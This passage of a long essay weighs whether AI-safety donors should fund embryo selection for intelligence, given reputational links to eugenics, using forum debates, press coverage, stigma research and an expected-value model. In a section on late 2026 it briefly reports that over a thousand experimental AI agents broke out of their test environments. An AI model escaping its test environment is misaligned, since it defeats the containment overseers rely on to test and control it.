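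According to this account, the speakers attracted people who were mainly interested in race and eugenics, and who used euphemisms such as "demographics" to see how strangers would react. Some later went to a party at the house of Curtis Yarvin, a writer who opposes democracy. Someone who had come to learn about forecasting might have had to spend the evening working out who around them was racist.

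The trouble at Manifest came from the choice of speakers, and nobody had asked the conference to fund enhancement. The author even welcomed the idea of healthier and smarter babies, and complained that the wrong person can ruin the good parts of a controversial idea.

Commenters disagreed about what makes a speaker unacceptable. One proposed that the problem was "exclusionary" beliefs, meaning beliefs about people who might take part, rather than controversy in general, since physicists can argue fiercely about quantum mechanics without making anyone in the room feel unwelcome. Another objected that any belief will put somebody off, and that demanding a speaker's removal because of one's own feelings is controlling. They tested the idea on an imaginary guest who believes that people called Bob don't count morally but promises to be polite to them. A third participant replied that the example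 was too simple, because nobody has spent centuries denying rights to people called Bob.

A speaker who ranks races by intelligence fails the first commenter's test, but one who explains how to edit an embryo safely probably passes. A talk on embryo selection for intelligence is a harder case, because people with intellectual disabilities may feel that it is about them. A conference that wanted to discuss enhancement could avoid much of the trouble, but probably not all of it, by choosing carefully whom to invite.

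Manifest's organisers may also have missed out on a grant because of their guests. One of them later speculated that Open Philanthropy had come to see them as too great a reputational risk, partly because of their speakers. This would fit with Dustin Moskovitz's wish not to pay for a platform for someone he loathed. But the same person said that Open Philanthropy had never funded the organisers, and that in the early days it had found them too hard to make sense of.

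### The argument that keeps coming back

Effective altruists discuss much of this on the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can post. In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman published *Most people endorse some form of 'eugenics'* there. She pointed to practices that count as eugenics but that liberal societies already permit, and argued that people who condemn all eugenics are inconsistent. Many people commented, most of them calmly.

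The following year another member warned the forum about Fleischman's connections. Citing an investigation by a British anti-fascist organisation, the member said Fleischman hosted a podcast for Aporia, a magazine the member described as run by far-right activists. The member probably agreed with much of the original article and cautiously favoured genetic enhancement in the long run, but worried that the people who promote it seemed to move too easily from well-meaning contrarianism to far-right activism. A reply pointed out that Aporia had published the same article under another title, so readers should not count it as a second offence. The connections did not weaken the article's argument, but they gave readers a reason to wonder whom it was meant to help.

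The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the forum's treatment of these subjects in a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism. In 2026, a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* linked to two of Thorstad's articles and listed six earlier forum posts. Judging by their titles, three were about genetic enhancement and two condemned racism. The sixth was Fleischman's. Benson-Tilsen had missed them all because he had searched for "human intelligence amplification" rather than "genetic enhancement".

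The person who replied to him, clearly tired of the subject, made the most direct case against discussing it. The objector argued that reopening the question undermines effective altruists who work in the global south, puts the movement's credibility in global health at serious risk, and makes the movement less welcoming to racial groups that suffered oppression and genocide in the name of eugenics. The objector believed these harms occur even if nobody mentions race, because of the history, and that many people who would have been excellent effective altruists had already stayed away.

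The first part of the objection is that charities can be harmed by association. A charity that distributes malaria nets in several African countries depends on the trust of health ministries and families. If a local newspaper reports that the charity's supporters debate whether some groups are born less intelligent, the charity may lose that trust over a debate it had no part in. This is plausible, but the objector did not name a ministry, partner or project that had been affected.

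Benson-Tilsen accepted part of this objection. He thinks a movement can find a way of using reprogenetics that really is free of racism and coercion, but he saw a separate problem in that a newcomer might not be able to tell that it had. He had thought much less about this second problem and asked whether the objector considered it hopeless.

He also complained that effective altruists had been silent about enhancement. He thought they were entitled to reject it without debate, but that if they had done so, they owed everyone a public statement. Such a statement would be useful to people like him, but a leader who fears bad publicity has little reason to write one. A statement rejecting enhancement would start the discussion the leader wanted to avoid, and one that did not rule it out would attract journalists.

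Another participant supported putting a little money into enhancement as a hedge against AI catastrophe but opposed making it a top cause, partly because it divides effective altruists. This person recommended starting with disease and perhaps intelligence, and leaving personality and trivial traits for later, because critics would seize on the image of parents choosing children like fashionable dogs. Benson-Tilsen preferred to discuss everything openly from the start, because people would think of those traits anyway.

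This dispute began with a proposal to fund enhancement, unlike the other forum disputes, which were about Fleischman or racism. Benson-Tilsen said he was interested only in differences between individuals, but the objector's reply did not depend on Benson-Tilsen having said anything about race. If the objector is right, careful wording and a better guest list will only partly reduce the damage.

### When reporters start from a project

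Mother Jones's April 2026 article is a better test of how the press treats enhancement itself, because it begins with Benson-Tilsen's organisation, the Berkeley Genomics Project. It presents his motive accurately, including that he worked on the problem for seven years and concluded that nobody is yet clever enough to solve it.

The article then discusses Benson-Tilsen alongside forced sterilisation, Nazi Germany, an embryo-screening executive who once published a paper called "Defending Eugenics", and Malcolm Collins, who worries about who is having children. Collins and his wife had invested in Bootstrap Bio, a start-up that has since closed for lack of money. Its founders wrote in 2023 that everyone's life might depend on a few hundred engineers and mathematicians. Benson-Tilsen's views are quite different from Collins's, and the article reports that he wants the technology to be cheap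 and available to all.

The article focuses less on race than on money. Its main complaint is that the billionaires who finance AI are also financing a genetic answer to it, when they could simply slow down. The reporter asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop such investors from hijacking a well-intentioned entrepreneur's work. After a long pause, he admitted he had no great answer.

A funder of enhancement should expect this even if every grantee behaves well. Reporters would write about a project's associates even if the project itself had never invited a racist to speak. The question about investors was fair and predictable, and a funder could reduce the damage by preparing a better answer to it than Benson-Tilsen's.

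This article seems to have done little harm to AI safety so far. It mentions Benson-Tilsen's old employer, but it treats the danger from AI as real, or at least as something serious people believe in, and it mainly criticizes the companies.

### Has anyone left?

For a funder, the objector's claim about lost recruits may matter more than any headline, because AI safety depends on a fairly small number of talented people. The claim is also very hard to check, because a student who reads one thread about race, dislikes it and never returns leaves no record. Benson-Tilsen asked to hear from anyone whom reprogenetics had driven away or nearly driven away, but he recognised that most of them might not want to talk.

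There are a few first-hand accounts. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, Banu found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard to take and did not plan to join in at length. Banu would be "uncomfortable and upset" to belong to a community that discussed the subject without empathy and rigour. This was a warning from someone already inside the movement, not a resignation. One Manifest attendee wrote about the event under a pseudonym for fear of spoiling relations with other rationalists, but would probably go again.

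The available numbers measure attention. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Bostrom apology* page lists four posts that drew 347 comments in total, 211 of them in a thread opened specially for the discussion. The post about Manifest drew 246. Members spent a great deal of time on the two controversies that they could have spent on other things. The comment counts are little help in estimating how many people left, since the people who comment are mostly those who stayed.

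The evidence on staff and donors is no better. The Future of Humanity Institute shrank because Oxford would not let it hire, and it had offers of money that the university's rules made too difficult to accept. Ough does not report that any donor withdrew over the email.

Even good membership figures would be hard to interpret, because FTX collapsed about two months before Bostrom published his apology. A fall in applications in early 2023 might be due to the fraud, the email or both. A survey could separate these effects by asking former members, and people who had considered joining, which events they had heard of and which had put them off. It would need to list enhancement separately from remarks about race. No account of these episodes includes such figures, so the claim that talk of enhancement drives people away still rests on anecdotes.

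## Would funding enhancement discredit AI safety with policymakers?

A funder may worry more about officials no longer listening than about losing recruits. For that to happen, a grant has to become public, an opponent or reporter has to link it to eugenics, policymakers have to see the funder as part of AI safety, and they have to discount what AI-safety groups tell them as a result. If each of these four steps had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, there would be a 24 per cent chance of all four happening. The early steps are probably more than 70 per cent likely for a large funder of genetic enhancement, and most of the uncertainty is about whether policymakers would care.

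### How the news would travel

Large funders can't expect to keep a grant quiet. Good Ventures describes its grants online, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has openly invited applications for enhancement work. Opponents also search for funding connections. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* announces a map of the movement's network. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces the funding behind *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backs Encode AI, one of two non-profits that helped with the letter, and anyone who looks up the fund's website will find the enhancement round too.

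Reporters would probably make the link with eugenics themselves, as Mother Jones did when it wrote about Benson-Tilsen's small advocacy project. A grant for embryo selection from an AI safety funder would be a bigger story. It would be much harder to write such a story about software or drugs for adults.

The funders are already publicly identified with AI safety. Yáñez-Richards (2026) names Moskovitz and Tallinn among effective altruism's patrons in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, which explains why the movement collided with the White House. The Stanford Review counts even an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as a tie. Denying membership doesn't help much. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, but The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an AFP report, still lists his connections to it. One is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder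 of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to his sister.

### Guilt by association

Hollywood provides some of the best evidence that a bad reputation spreads to innocent people. In the early 1950s the film industry blacklisted about 300 actors, writers and others suspected of being communists. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied employment in feature films from 1945 to 1960 to see what happened to people who were not blacklisted but had worked with someone who later was. These people could not have avoided the connection by being careful, because the blacklisting came afterwards.

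Stanford GSB's *Hollywood's "Red Scare" Spread Stigma by Association* (2010) reports that such a tie reduced an artist's chances of finding work by 13 per cent, and by 20 per cent for actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer. Success gave little protection. The drop was 16 per cent for people who had appeared in a top-ten film, compared with 10 per cent for similar people in less popular films. For Oscar winners, it was 9 per cent.

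This timing is bad for a funder's other grantees, because a group that took money for testing AI systems in 2024 could suffer for an embryo grant that the same funder made in 2027. But the innocent artists kept most of their prospects, even during one of the harshest moral panics in American history. AI safety groups would also be harder to replace than actors. Studios could recast a role fairly easily, but a senator who wants to know whether an AI system can escape its test environment has fewer people to ask.

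Association can do harm even without a blacklist. Pacific Standard's *Are Ties to a Notorious Institution a Career Killer?* describes experiments in which people read about an employee charged with corporate fraud, then judged a colleague of his who had done nothing wrong. They thought worse of the colleague and were less willing to recommend hiring him. Two charities that share a donor are less closely connected than two colleagues, so the effect on them would presumably be smaller.

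The harm may also last longer for the associates than for the person who caused it. *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets*, which also studies Hollywood, argues that as the blacklist lost its force, the stigma persisted more strongly for co-workers than for the blacklisted artists. It suggests that employers knew they had been prejudiced against blacklisted people and corrected for it, but did not notice their prejudice against the co-workers. Hollywood is a distant comparison, but Americans might similarly come to accept embryo selection, as they did IVF, while officials stayed vaguely wary of AI groups that had once shared its funder.

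The closest evidence on how politicians react is about companies. *Blacklisted Businesses* (McDonnell and Werner, 2016) examined what happened to firms' political connections after 203 consumer boycotts organised by activists. After a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the firm's campaign contributions, Congress invited the firm to testify less often, and the government awarded it fewer contracts. Invitations to testify are the most relevant measure here, because AI-safety groups mostly want lawmakers to hear their advice.

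Politicians don't necessarily cut off a controversial firm completely. In *Business, Boycotts, and Backroom Politics*, Werner told Brooks that boycotted companies turned to lobbying, which was harder for the public to trace than donations. Contributions from the company's political committee fell, while its chief executive's personal contributions rose. An AI-safety group in the same position might keep some influence through private meetings with a senator's staff but lose the chance to make its case publicly at a hearing.

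Werner also thinks that a firm's existing reputation matters a lot. Uber's customers were already angry about other things when its chief executive joined an advisory council to Donald Trump, and Werner compared the appointment to a lit match near petrol. AI safety already has many enemies in Washington, so on this view it is a bad time to fund something they could use against it.

Neither the Hollywood research nor the boycott research examines whether lawmakers discount a group's advice because of what its funder did elsewhere. The Hollywood research covers innocent third parties, but none of them are politicians. The boycott research does cover politicians, but only in cases where activists had targeted a firm directly. It is reasonable to expect some effect, but a funder could not responsibly estimate its size.

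### The allies who might leave

Some religious conservatives could support slowing AI down, but they are also likely to object to choosing embryos. An essay by DataRepublican accuses effective altruists of "spiritual rebellion" for appointing themselves "the God in charge of the future" when Christians should entrust the future to God. But it also says many conservatives would agree with effective altruists about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. These conservatives would reject a 70 per cent chance of preventing the next swine flu if it came with a 1 per cent risk that a virus escapes and kills 10 million people.

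Similar reasoning could persuade these readers to oppose a reckless race to build AI. But they would have a strong reason to avoid AI-safety funders who supported embryo selection, since it usually means discarding or freezing the embryos that parents don't choose. The Ethics and Public Policy Center is hostile to technology companies, so it might sympathize with limits on them, but not with a funder who paid for embryo tests.

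Progressives have different complaints. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* accuses effective altruists of deferring to "a chosen elite" and justifying the concentration of wealth and power. A plan for billionaires to pay for the birth of a few geniuses who then save everyone else would seem to confirm both charges. The donor could answer that the technology would be open to all parents, but this is less convincing while IVF costs so much.

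Civil-rights groups that object to biased algorithms would have another reason to stay away, since genetic scores work poorly for Black families and a funder of embryo selection could be paying for the kind of unequal technology these groups oppose. This is inferred from their likely interests, and no such group is known to have left an AI coalition over it.

Disability organisations have grievances against effective altruism that are older than the argument about AI. The New Republic reports that the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped inspire the movement, argued in a talk that philanthropists should not buy a guide dog for a blind American when the money could treat blindness in poorer countries. He has also said that newborn infants do not have the same claim to life as self-aware people. Even a funder who had never read Singer would appear to be putting these views into practice if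 they paid to select embryos for intelligence.

The evidence for these risks comes mostly from writers and think tanks. A disability organisation deciding whether to sign a letter about AI might behave differently, particularly if the letter concerned an issue that directly affected its members, such as automated decisions about benefits.

### The law

Some enhancement grants are more political than others because of the law. A funder who wanted parents to use embryo editing would eventually need lawmakers to lift the American ban. The funder would then be asking the government to loosen its control of one powerful technology while its AI grantees asked for tighter control of another. There is a coherent case for doing both, but policymakers would need patience to follow it.

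Embryo selection is already legal and commercially available, so a funder could support it without asking for a new law. The funder might still have to oppose restrictions like those the Ethics and Public Policy Center wants. A donor supporting drugs and software for adults would seldom have to ask for a new law or oppose restrictions.

### What opponents have attacked so far

Most political attacks on AI safety have been about power, money and pessimism. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation*, written around the American election of 2024, warned that longtermism and transhumanism were spreading through government and academia with the help of Silicon Valley billionaires. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened its $200 million contract. The Dossier's *The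 Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* blamed effective altruists who think their moral calculations entitle them to override constitutional processes.

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that leading administration voices were targeting the movement, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy. The administration accused them of promoting "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics said the campaign distracted from growing public concern about AI.

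Critics have insulted effective altruism in various ways, but none of the insults quoted here concerns heredity. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial carried by the Hindustan Times, quotes Hegseth's phrase "defective altruism" and a Pentagon promise that the United States will never be an effective-altruist country. Yáñez-Richards describes a White House memo calling the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, and quotes an executive at the defence contractor Palantir who likened the movement's concern with AI safety to Marxism.

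Independent critics on the right have focused on who gains from a slowdown. DataRepublican raises the possibility that companies about to sell shares to the public are seeking regulatory capture, using government rules to protect themselves from competitors. The Stanford Review describes a premeditated effort by a network of charities, researchers and political committees, and cites donations as evidence. DataRepublican also says effective altruists would work with Democrats and China if it helped them stop AI. Under this administration, looking like a front for the Democrats is probably more dangerous to AI safety than looking like a front for eugenicists.

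Two hostile articles from opposite sides of politics do make the charge of eugenics, but neither is objecting to intelligence enhancement. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?*, from the right, claims that effective altruism judges human value by cognition and "skates very closely along eugenics lines", based on Singer's views about infants. The New Republic, on the left, uses the word "eugenic" for Sam Bankman-Fried's idea of buying the island nation of Nauru as a bunker from which a few effective altruists could repopulate the planet.

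Like Gebru and Torres, these critics didn't need an enhancement grant to make the accusation. But a large grant to select embryos for intelligence would make The Dossier's complaint about judging people by cognition harder to dismiss.

Dropping a cause may not end the association either. Good Ventures stopped paying for research on shrimp and insects in 2024. Two years later, DataRepublican still used shrimp to ridicule the movement, in an essay that cited Rethink Priorities' figures as if 32 shrimp had the same moral weight as one person. DataRepublican did concede that the researchers did not claim to be setting absolute worth. Moskovitz may have spared himself some personal trouble by leaving the field, but AI safety still faces ridicule over shrimp.

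The Economist's editorial observes that critics of AI "doomerism" find it easier to attack the people than their arguments. If so, opponents will use whatever is available, and one more embarrassing grant may not add much to the existing attacks over shrimp, Bankman-Fried and Marxism. An accusation of eugenics could still be more damaging because it would reach a different audience. Many progressives would dismiss an insult from the Pentagon but take that accusation seriously.

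### The institute that said it openly

If supporting enhancement were enough to discredit AI safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should have suffered for it by now, because its co-founder, Yudkowsky, openly supports enhancement. In 2025, he and the institute's president, Nate Soares, also published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everybody.

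Yudkowsky's support for enhancement has not stopped some lawmakers from listening to him and Soares. thezvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that their book persuaded Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to take the danger of extinction seriously. The post also quotes an interview in which Soares said he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a widely read warning about AI, about six members of Congress came through a meeting that Soares had planned with one representative, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

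Critics have attacked Yudkowsky on other grounds. The New Republic portrays him as having a messianic view of himself, calls him an associate of Peter Thiel, and discusses his Harry Potter story of more than 600,000 words, which brought many readers to his ideas. AFP introduces him simply as a writer who has warned since the 2000s that AI could wipe out humanity. Mother Jones did connect the institute with enhancement, but through a former employee's project.

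This is encouraging for a funder, but it is weak evidence. The members who met Soares may not have known about Yudkowsky's interest in enhancement. They were also only six people, about 1 per cent of Congress, and members who found the institute too strange would not have met him. The six wanted to hear about AI, and they could accept the institute's warning without accepting its whole plan.

Paying for enhancement also invites more scrutiny than recommending it. A journalist can look into a grant's date, amount and recipient laboratory, but an opinion in an essay offers little to investigate. If something went wrong with an edited embryo, press coverage would include the donor. The institute also speaks mainly for itself, whereas officials who distrusted Coefficient Giving could come to distrust its many grantees too.

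The institute's experience therefore suggests that a group can openly support enhancement and still have policymakers listen to it. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if Good Ventures funded a programme to select or edit embryos for intelligence.

### What there was to lose after September 2026

AI safety had much more influence to lose by October 2026 than a year earlier. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than a thousand experimental AI agents had broken out of their test environments. The Stanford Review reports that two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. In September, Altman and Amodei appeared before the United Nations Security Council and supported international safeguards. Members of Congress who had once been hard to reach were asking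 for meetings.

The same proportional loss of access does more harm when more people want a group's advice. Suppose a group used to get ten meetings a year with lawmakers and now gets sixty. If a funder's enhancement grant reduced that number by 13 per cent, the figure from Hollywood, the group would have lost about one meeting a year before and would lose about eight now. The real percentage could be close to zero or much larger.

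The new interest also gives AI safety some protection. A representative who believes that a dangerous system might escape within a year has a strong reason to hear from people who understand it, whatever else those people's donors have funded. Lawmakers continued to seek advice in September while the White House was attacking effective altruism, which suggests that advisers can keep some access despite a hostile label. But those attacks were partisan and may have made some Democrats more willing to listen, whereas a eugenics scandal would give Democrats no such reason to support AI safety.

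The average loss of support across Congress could also understate the harm. If a bill on AI were close to passing, a few members could decide it, and those most likely to object to embryo selection might include the religious conservatives whose votes would make the bill bipartisan. Losing five of them could do more harm than losing twenty members whose votes the bill did not need.

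## When is avoiding enhancement worth what it gives up?

A donor who has no moral objection to enhancement still has to weigh what a grant might achieve against the harm it might do to the donor's other work. A simple rule is to fund enhancement if

B − A > (p₁ − p₀) × d × S + k

B is the value of the enhancement grant, and A is the value of the same money spent elsewhere. S is the value of everything the donor funds in AI safety, and d is the share of S that would be lost if people came to associate the donor with eugenics. The chance of that happening is p₁ with the grant and p₀ without it. The value of the time and attention the grant would take is k. The rule uses the difference between p₁ and p₀ because staying out of enhancement can't prevent damage that would happen anyway.

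### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. S is 100, so one unit is a hundredth of what the donor's AI-safety grants achieve. The enhancement grant would take 1 per cent of the budget, which would achieve one unit if spent elsewhere, so A is 1. B is 1.5, p₁ is 15 per cent, d is 5 per cent and k is zero.

If no comparable donor has funded enhancement, p₀ might be zero. The expected loss is then 0.15 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 the donor would gain, so a first mover should abstain. Once another AI-risk funder has funded enhancement, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund has, p₀ might be 10 per cent. The expected loss then falls to 0.25, so a later entrant should fund the same grant.

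A later entrant with a 10 per cent risk of losing 5 units already has an expected loss of 0.5 units, whether or not it funds anything. If the first donor's grant created that risk, the first donor imposed a loss on everyone whom observers place in the same group. A first donor who cares about AI safety as a whole should count that loss too. Including one other portfolio of the same size raises the first donor's expected loss from 0.75 to 1.25 units.

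The example also assumes p₁ is 15 per cent for both donors. But a second grant might turn a small story into a large one and raise p₁ to 25 per cent. The difference would then be 15 points again, and the later donor should also abstain.

### How easily the answer changes

Nobody has measured d for a grant of this kind. If d is 3 per cent, even the first mover should fund, because its expected loss is 0.45. If d is 13 per cent, the figure for work lost by innocent colleagues in the Hollywood blacklist, the later entrant should abstain, because its expected loss is 0.65.

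A modest k can also be enough to rule out the grant. If dealing with critics takes 0.3 units from the later entrant, its total loss is 0.55 and the grant is no longer worth making. For a foundation with a hundred staff, 0.3 per cent of their time is about four months of one person's work, and responding to a single unfavourable news story could easily take that long.

Small donors have less to lose. If S is 10 and the grant is the same size, the first mover's expected loss is 0.075. This supports leaving enhancement to them, unless observers would blame large donors anyway.

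The value of A is just as uncertain. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen says an extra dollar for alignment research now does much less good than one for enhancement or for a global ban on AGI research, though he admits this is controversial. He also argues that a field with very few people offers more to a newcomer than one with thousands. If he is right and A is only 0.5, the first mover should fund enhancement. But Coefficient Giving thinks it can offer outside donors AI-safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollars. For a donor who could fund those grants instead, A might be 2 or more, and enhancement would be the worse choice even if its reputation were not a concern.

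### How much cleverer would the children be?

Estimates of the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos range from about 3 to 11.5 IQ points, mainly because they assume tests of very different accuracy. The highest is from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They assumed that genetic differences among one couple's embryos would produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and, in effect, that a test could detect all of those differences. They still expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years.

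The lowest comes from the 2019 *Cell* study, by Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They used a real score, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ in a group of young Greek men, and simulated embryos from the men's DNA. The average gain was about 3 points with ten embryos. An approximate formula shows what would increase it:

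gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(log n)

The standard deviation of IQ, σ, is 15 points, r is the correlation between score and IQ, and n is the number of embryos. A thousand embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. A better score helps more. If the score explained four times as much of the variance in IQ, r would double and so would the gain, to about 6 points.

Most other estimates lie in between. The sceptical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that ten embryos could yield at most 6 points, even with an ideal version of the current type of score. The essayist Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the upper limit at 9. *How to Make Superbabies*, written by an advocate, gives a range of 3 to 7 for the start-up Heliospect. According to a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia, the online calculator from another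 company, Herasight, gives about 7.

These are averages, and any one child may turn out very differently. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, a score much more accurate than theirs raises the chosen embryo's expected IQ to about 106, but that child still has about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

AI-risk donors care mostly about exceptional people. Among 10,000 children on an ordinary bell curve, about 14 would have an IQ above 145. Adding 3 points to every child through selection would raise that to about 26, and adding 7 would raise it to about 57. A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's essays first estimated that 11 million living people have an IQ above 145. After a reply pointed out that this was too high, the commenter used a chatbot to come up with new estimates, ranging from 1 million to 7.5 million. By any of these estimates, the 43 extra people from a 7-point gain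 would hardly matter in the 2040s.

A grant's value must therefore come mostly from research into stronger methods. Shulman and Bostrom thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could greatly increase the effect of selection. Laboratories could then breed and select several generations of embryos without waiting for anyone to grow up. Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong reprogenetics technically possible within five to ten years. A $3 million grant would be 0.3 to 1.5 per cent of that amount.

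### The wait

A child conceived in 2026 will turn 20 in 2047. One critic in the *New cause area* discussion estimated that such a child would need 20 to 25 years before doing research. Benson-Tilsen thought 15 to 20 was more likely, because the mathematician John von Neumann was making important contributions at about 20. Von Neumann is a demanding standard even for an enhanced child, and stronger methods would also take years to develop. Another commenter guessed 50 years in all, because regulators would probably want to see one lightly altered generation reach adulthood safely before allowing bigger changes.

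Most forecasts of AI progress are much shorter than this. Even the commenter who guessed 50 years expected AGI in five to 20 years and superintelligence one to ten years after that, and considered this slower than the timelines Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were discussing. Another commenter, on tsvibt's overview, had worked on enhancement for several years before moving to alignment, and doubted that there was time for even one generation.

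Benson-Tilsen concedes a lot of this in his *FAQ* on the timeline objection, where he says that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he thinks nobody should put the chance of AGI arriving that soon above about 80 per cent. He argues that today's systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had already written, so their rapid improvement doesn't show that they can produce important new ideas. Each result that an AI system finds without a human example to copy weakens this argument.

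His more interesting reply is that enhancement is worth something even to people who expect AGI fairly soon. Writing as tsvibt (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, he calculated the value of starting a plan early. Let f(t) describe how likely the plan is to take t years, and let F(t) be the probability that AGI has destroyed the world by year t. Starting in year s₁ instead of a later year s₂ lowers the risk by

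∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

This is the chance that disaster happens after the early plan would have finished but before the late one would. For enhancement, he assumed that nothing useful happens for 20 years after the method exists, and that the enhanced people then go through ten stages of alignment research averaging two years each. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent a year, having the method in five years instead of ten lowers the risk by a little over 2.3 percentage points.

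The model assumes that AGI kills everyone unless the plan works, and that the enhanced researchers always succeed if they have enough time. He says anyone who doubts these assumptions should lower the result.

Turning the result into a value for B takes more invented numbers. Suppose each of the two assumptions has an even chance of being right, which leaves a quarter of the benefit. Suppose also that the donor's whole AI-safety portfolio lowers the risk by one percentage point, and that the grant brings the method forward by a month and a half. B is then about 1.5, as in the first example. Other yearly chances of AGI give very different answers:

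| Chance of AGI each year | Risk avoided by having the method 5 years sooner (percentage points) | B | B − A | First mover (needs 0.75) | Later entrant (needs 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.65 | 2.3 | 1.3 | Fund | Fund |
| 5% | 2.36 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Abstain | Fund |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.3 | −0.7 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 20% | 0.006 | About 0 | −1.0 | Abstain | Abstain |

A month and a half is a fairly generous estimate of the time a small grant would save. If spending the $200 million to $1 billion saved ten years and every dollar helped equally, $3 million would save between two and eight weeks.

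In this table, fear of eugenics changes the first mover's decision only if the donor puts the annual chance of AGI between about 4.3 and 6.3 per cent, which gives an even chance of AGI within about 11 to 16 years. If the chance is lower, the grant is worth making despite the stigma, and if it is higher, the money does more good elsewhere even if nobody objects. The exact limits depend on the invented numbers, but a donor who expects AGI by the early 2030s has reason to stay away even without considering reputation.

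Uncertainty about timelines helps Benson-Tilsen's case. A donor who thinks 3 and 10 per cent equally likely should average the two values of B, which gives about 1.3. Averaging the rates instead, to 6.5 per cent, would give a B of only about 0.9 and wrongly rule the grant out for a later entrant. The slow scenarios contribute most of the value, so a donor shouldn't ignore them just because the fast ones seem a little more likely.

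A pause in AI development would have a similar effect. If it cut the yearly chance from 10 to 3 per cent, even a first mover should make a grant that otherwise nobody should. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that if there is only one long-term solution, reaching it a year earlier is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. But in his model the plan takes 40 years on average after the method exists, and few international agreements have held that long against such strong commercial pressure. The pause also depends on politicians listening to AI-safety groups, and the grant might make that less likely, though in the example this reduces B by only about 0.01.

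A first mover could also wait for the stigma to fade. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, and suggests that approval could rise after a first success, as it did for IVF. At a 5 per cent yearly chance of AGI, waiting a year loses about 0.075 of B, while each one-point fall in p₁ gains back 0.05. Waiting is therefore better if p₁ is falling by more than 1.5 points a year. But if every donor waits, nobody will fund the successful birth that might change people's minds.

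### Could cleverer people make things worse?

B could also be negative. Benson-Tilsen collected the reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). He says he doesn't believe all of them, but some give him real pause. He assumes the technology would be open to everyone, so nobody could reserve it for people who promise to work on safety.

He separates "Red" AI research, which scales up known ideas at huge expense, from speculative "Blue" research, which a person can do on an ordinary computer. Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more, because it depends most on difficult ideas. Governments would also find Blue research harder to control, since there is no large data centre to inspect. Red research would benefit too, because rich companies could recruit many of the cleverest graduates. Regulation would gain less, because it depends on people patiently explaining the danger and on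 politicians finding time to act, and most of the adults involved would have been born too early to be enhanced.

Extra intelligence may also help alignment research less than it helps AI capabilities research. Many moderately clever people can improve AI systems in parallel, because they can try variations on something that already works. Alignment researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and they have to keep many constraints in mind at once, so their field would benefit mostly from a few people of extraordinary ability. Even if both kinds of research sped up equally, superintelligence could still arrive before alignment is solved, and it would arrive earlier than it otherwise would have.

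This argument is awkward for supporters of present-day embryo selection, which would produce many slightly cleverer people and hardly any extraordinary ones. If the argument is right, the enhancement parents can already buy helps the people building AI more than those trying to make it safe. But both this effect and the benefit of selection would be tiny, because the gains in intelligence are so small.

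Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, defends enhancement with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence probably helps. His own list includes a good objection, that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could be dangerous.

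His better argument rests on the difference between building AI and building it safely. People who only want a powerful system can learn from repeated failures, but those who want a safe one may get only one try. They must therefore work out more in advance, which is where extra intelligence should help most. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people share basic motives with one another in a way that machines do not. It also suggests that smarter people could design better treaties and institutions even if they failed to solve alignment. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also lists enhancement among the things that could lower the risk from AI.

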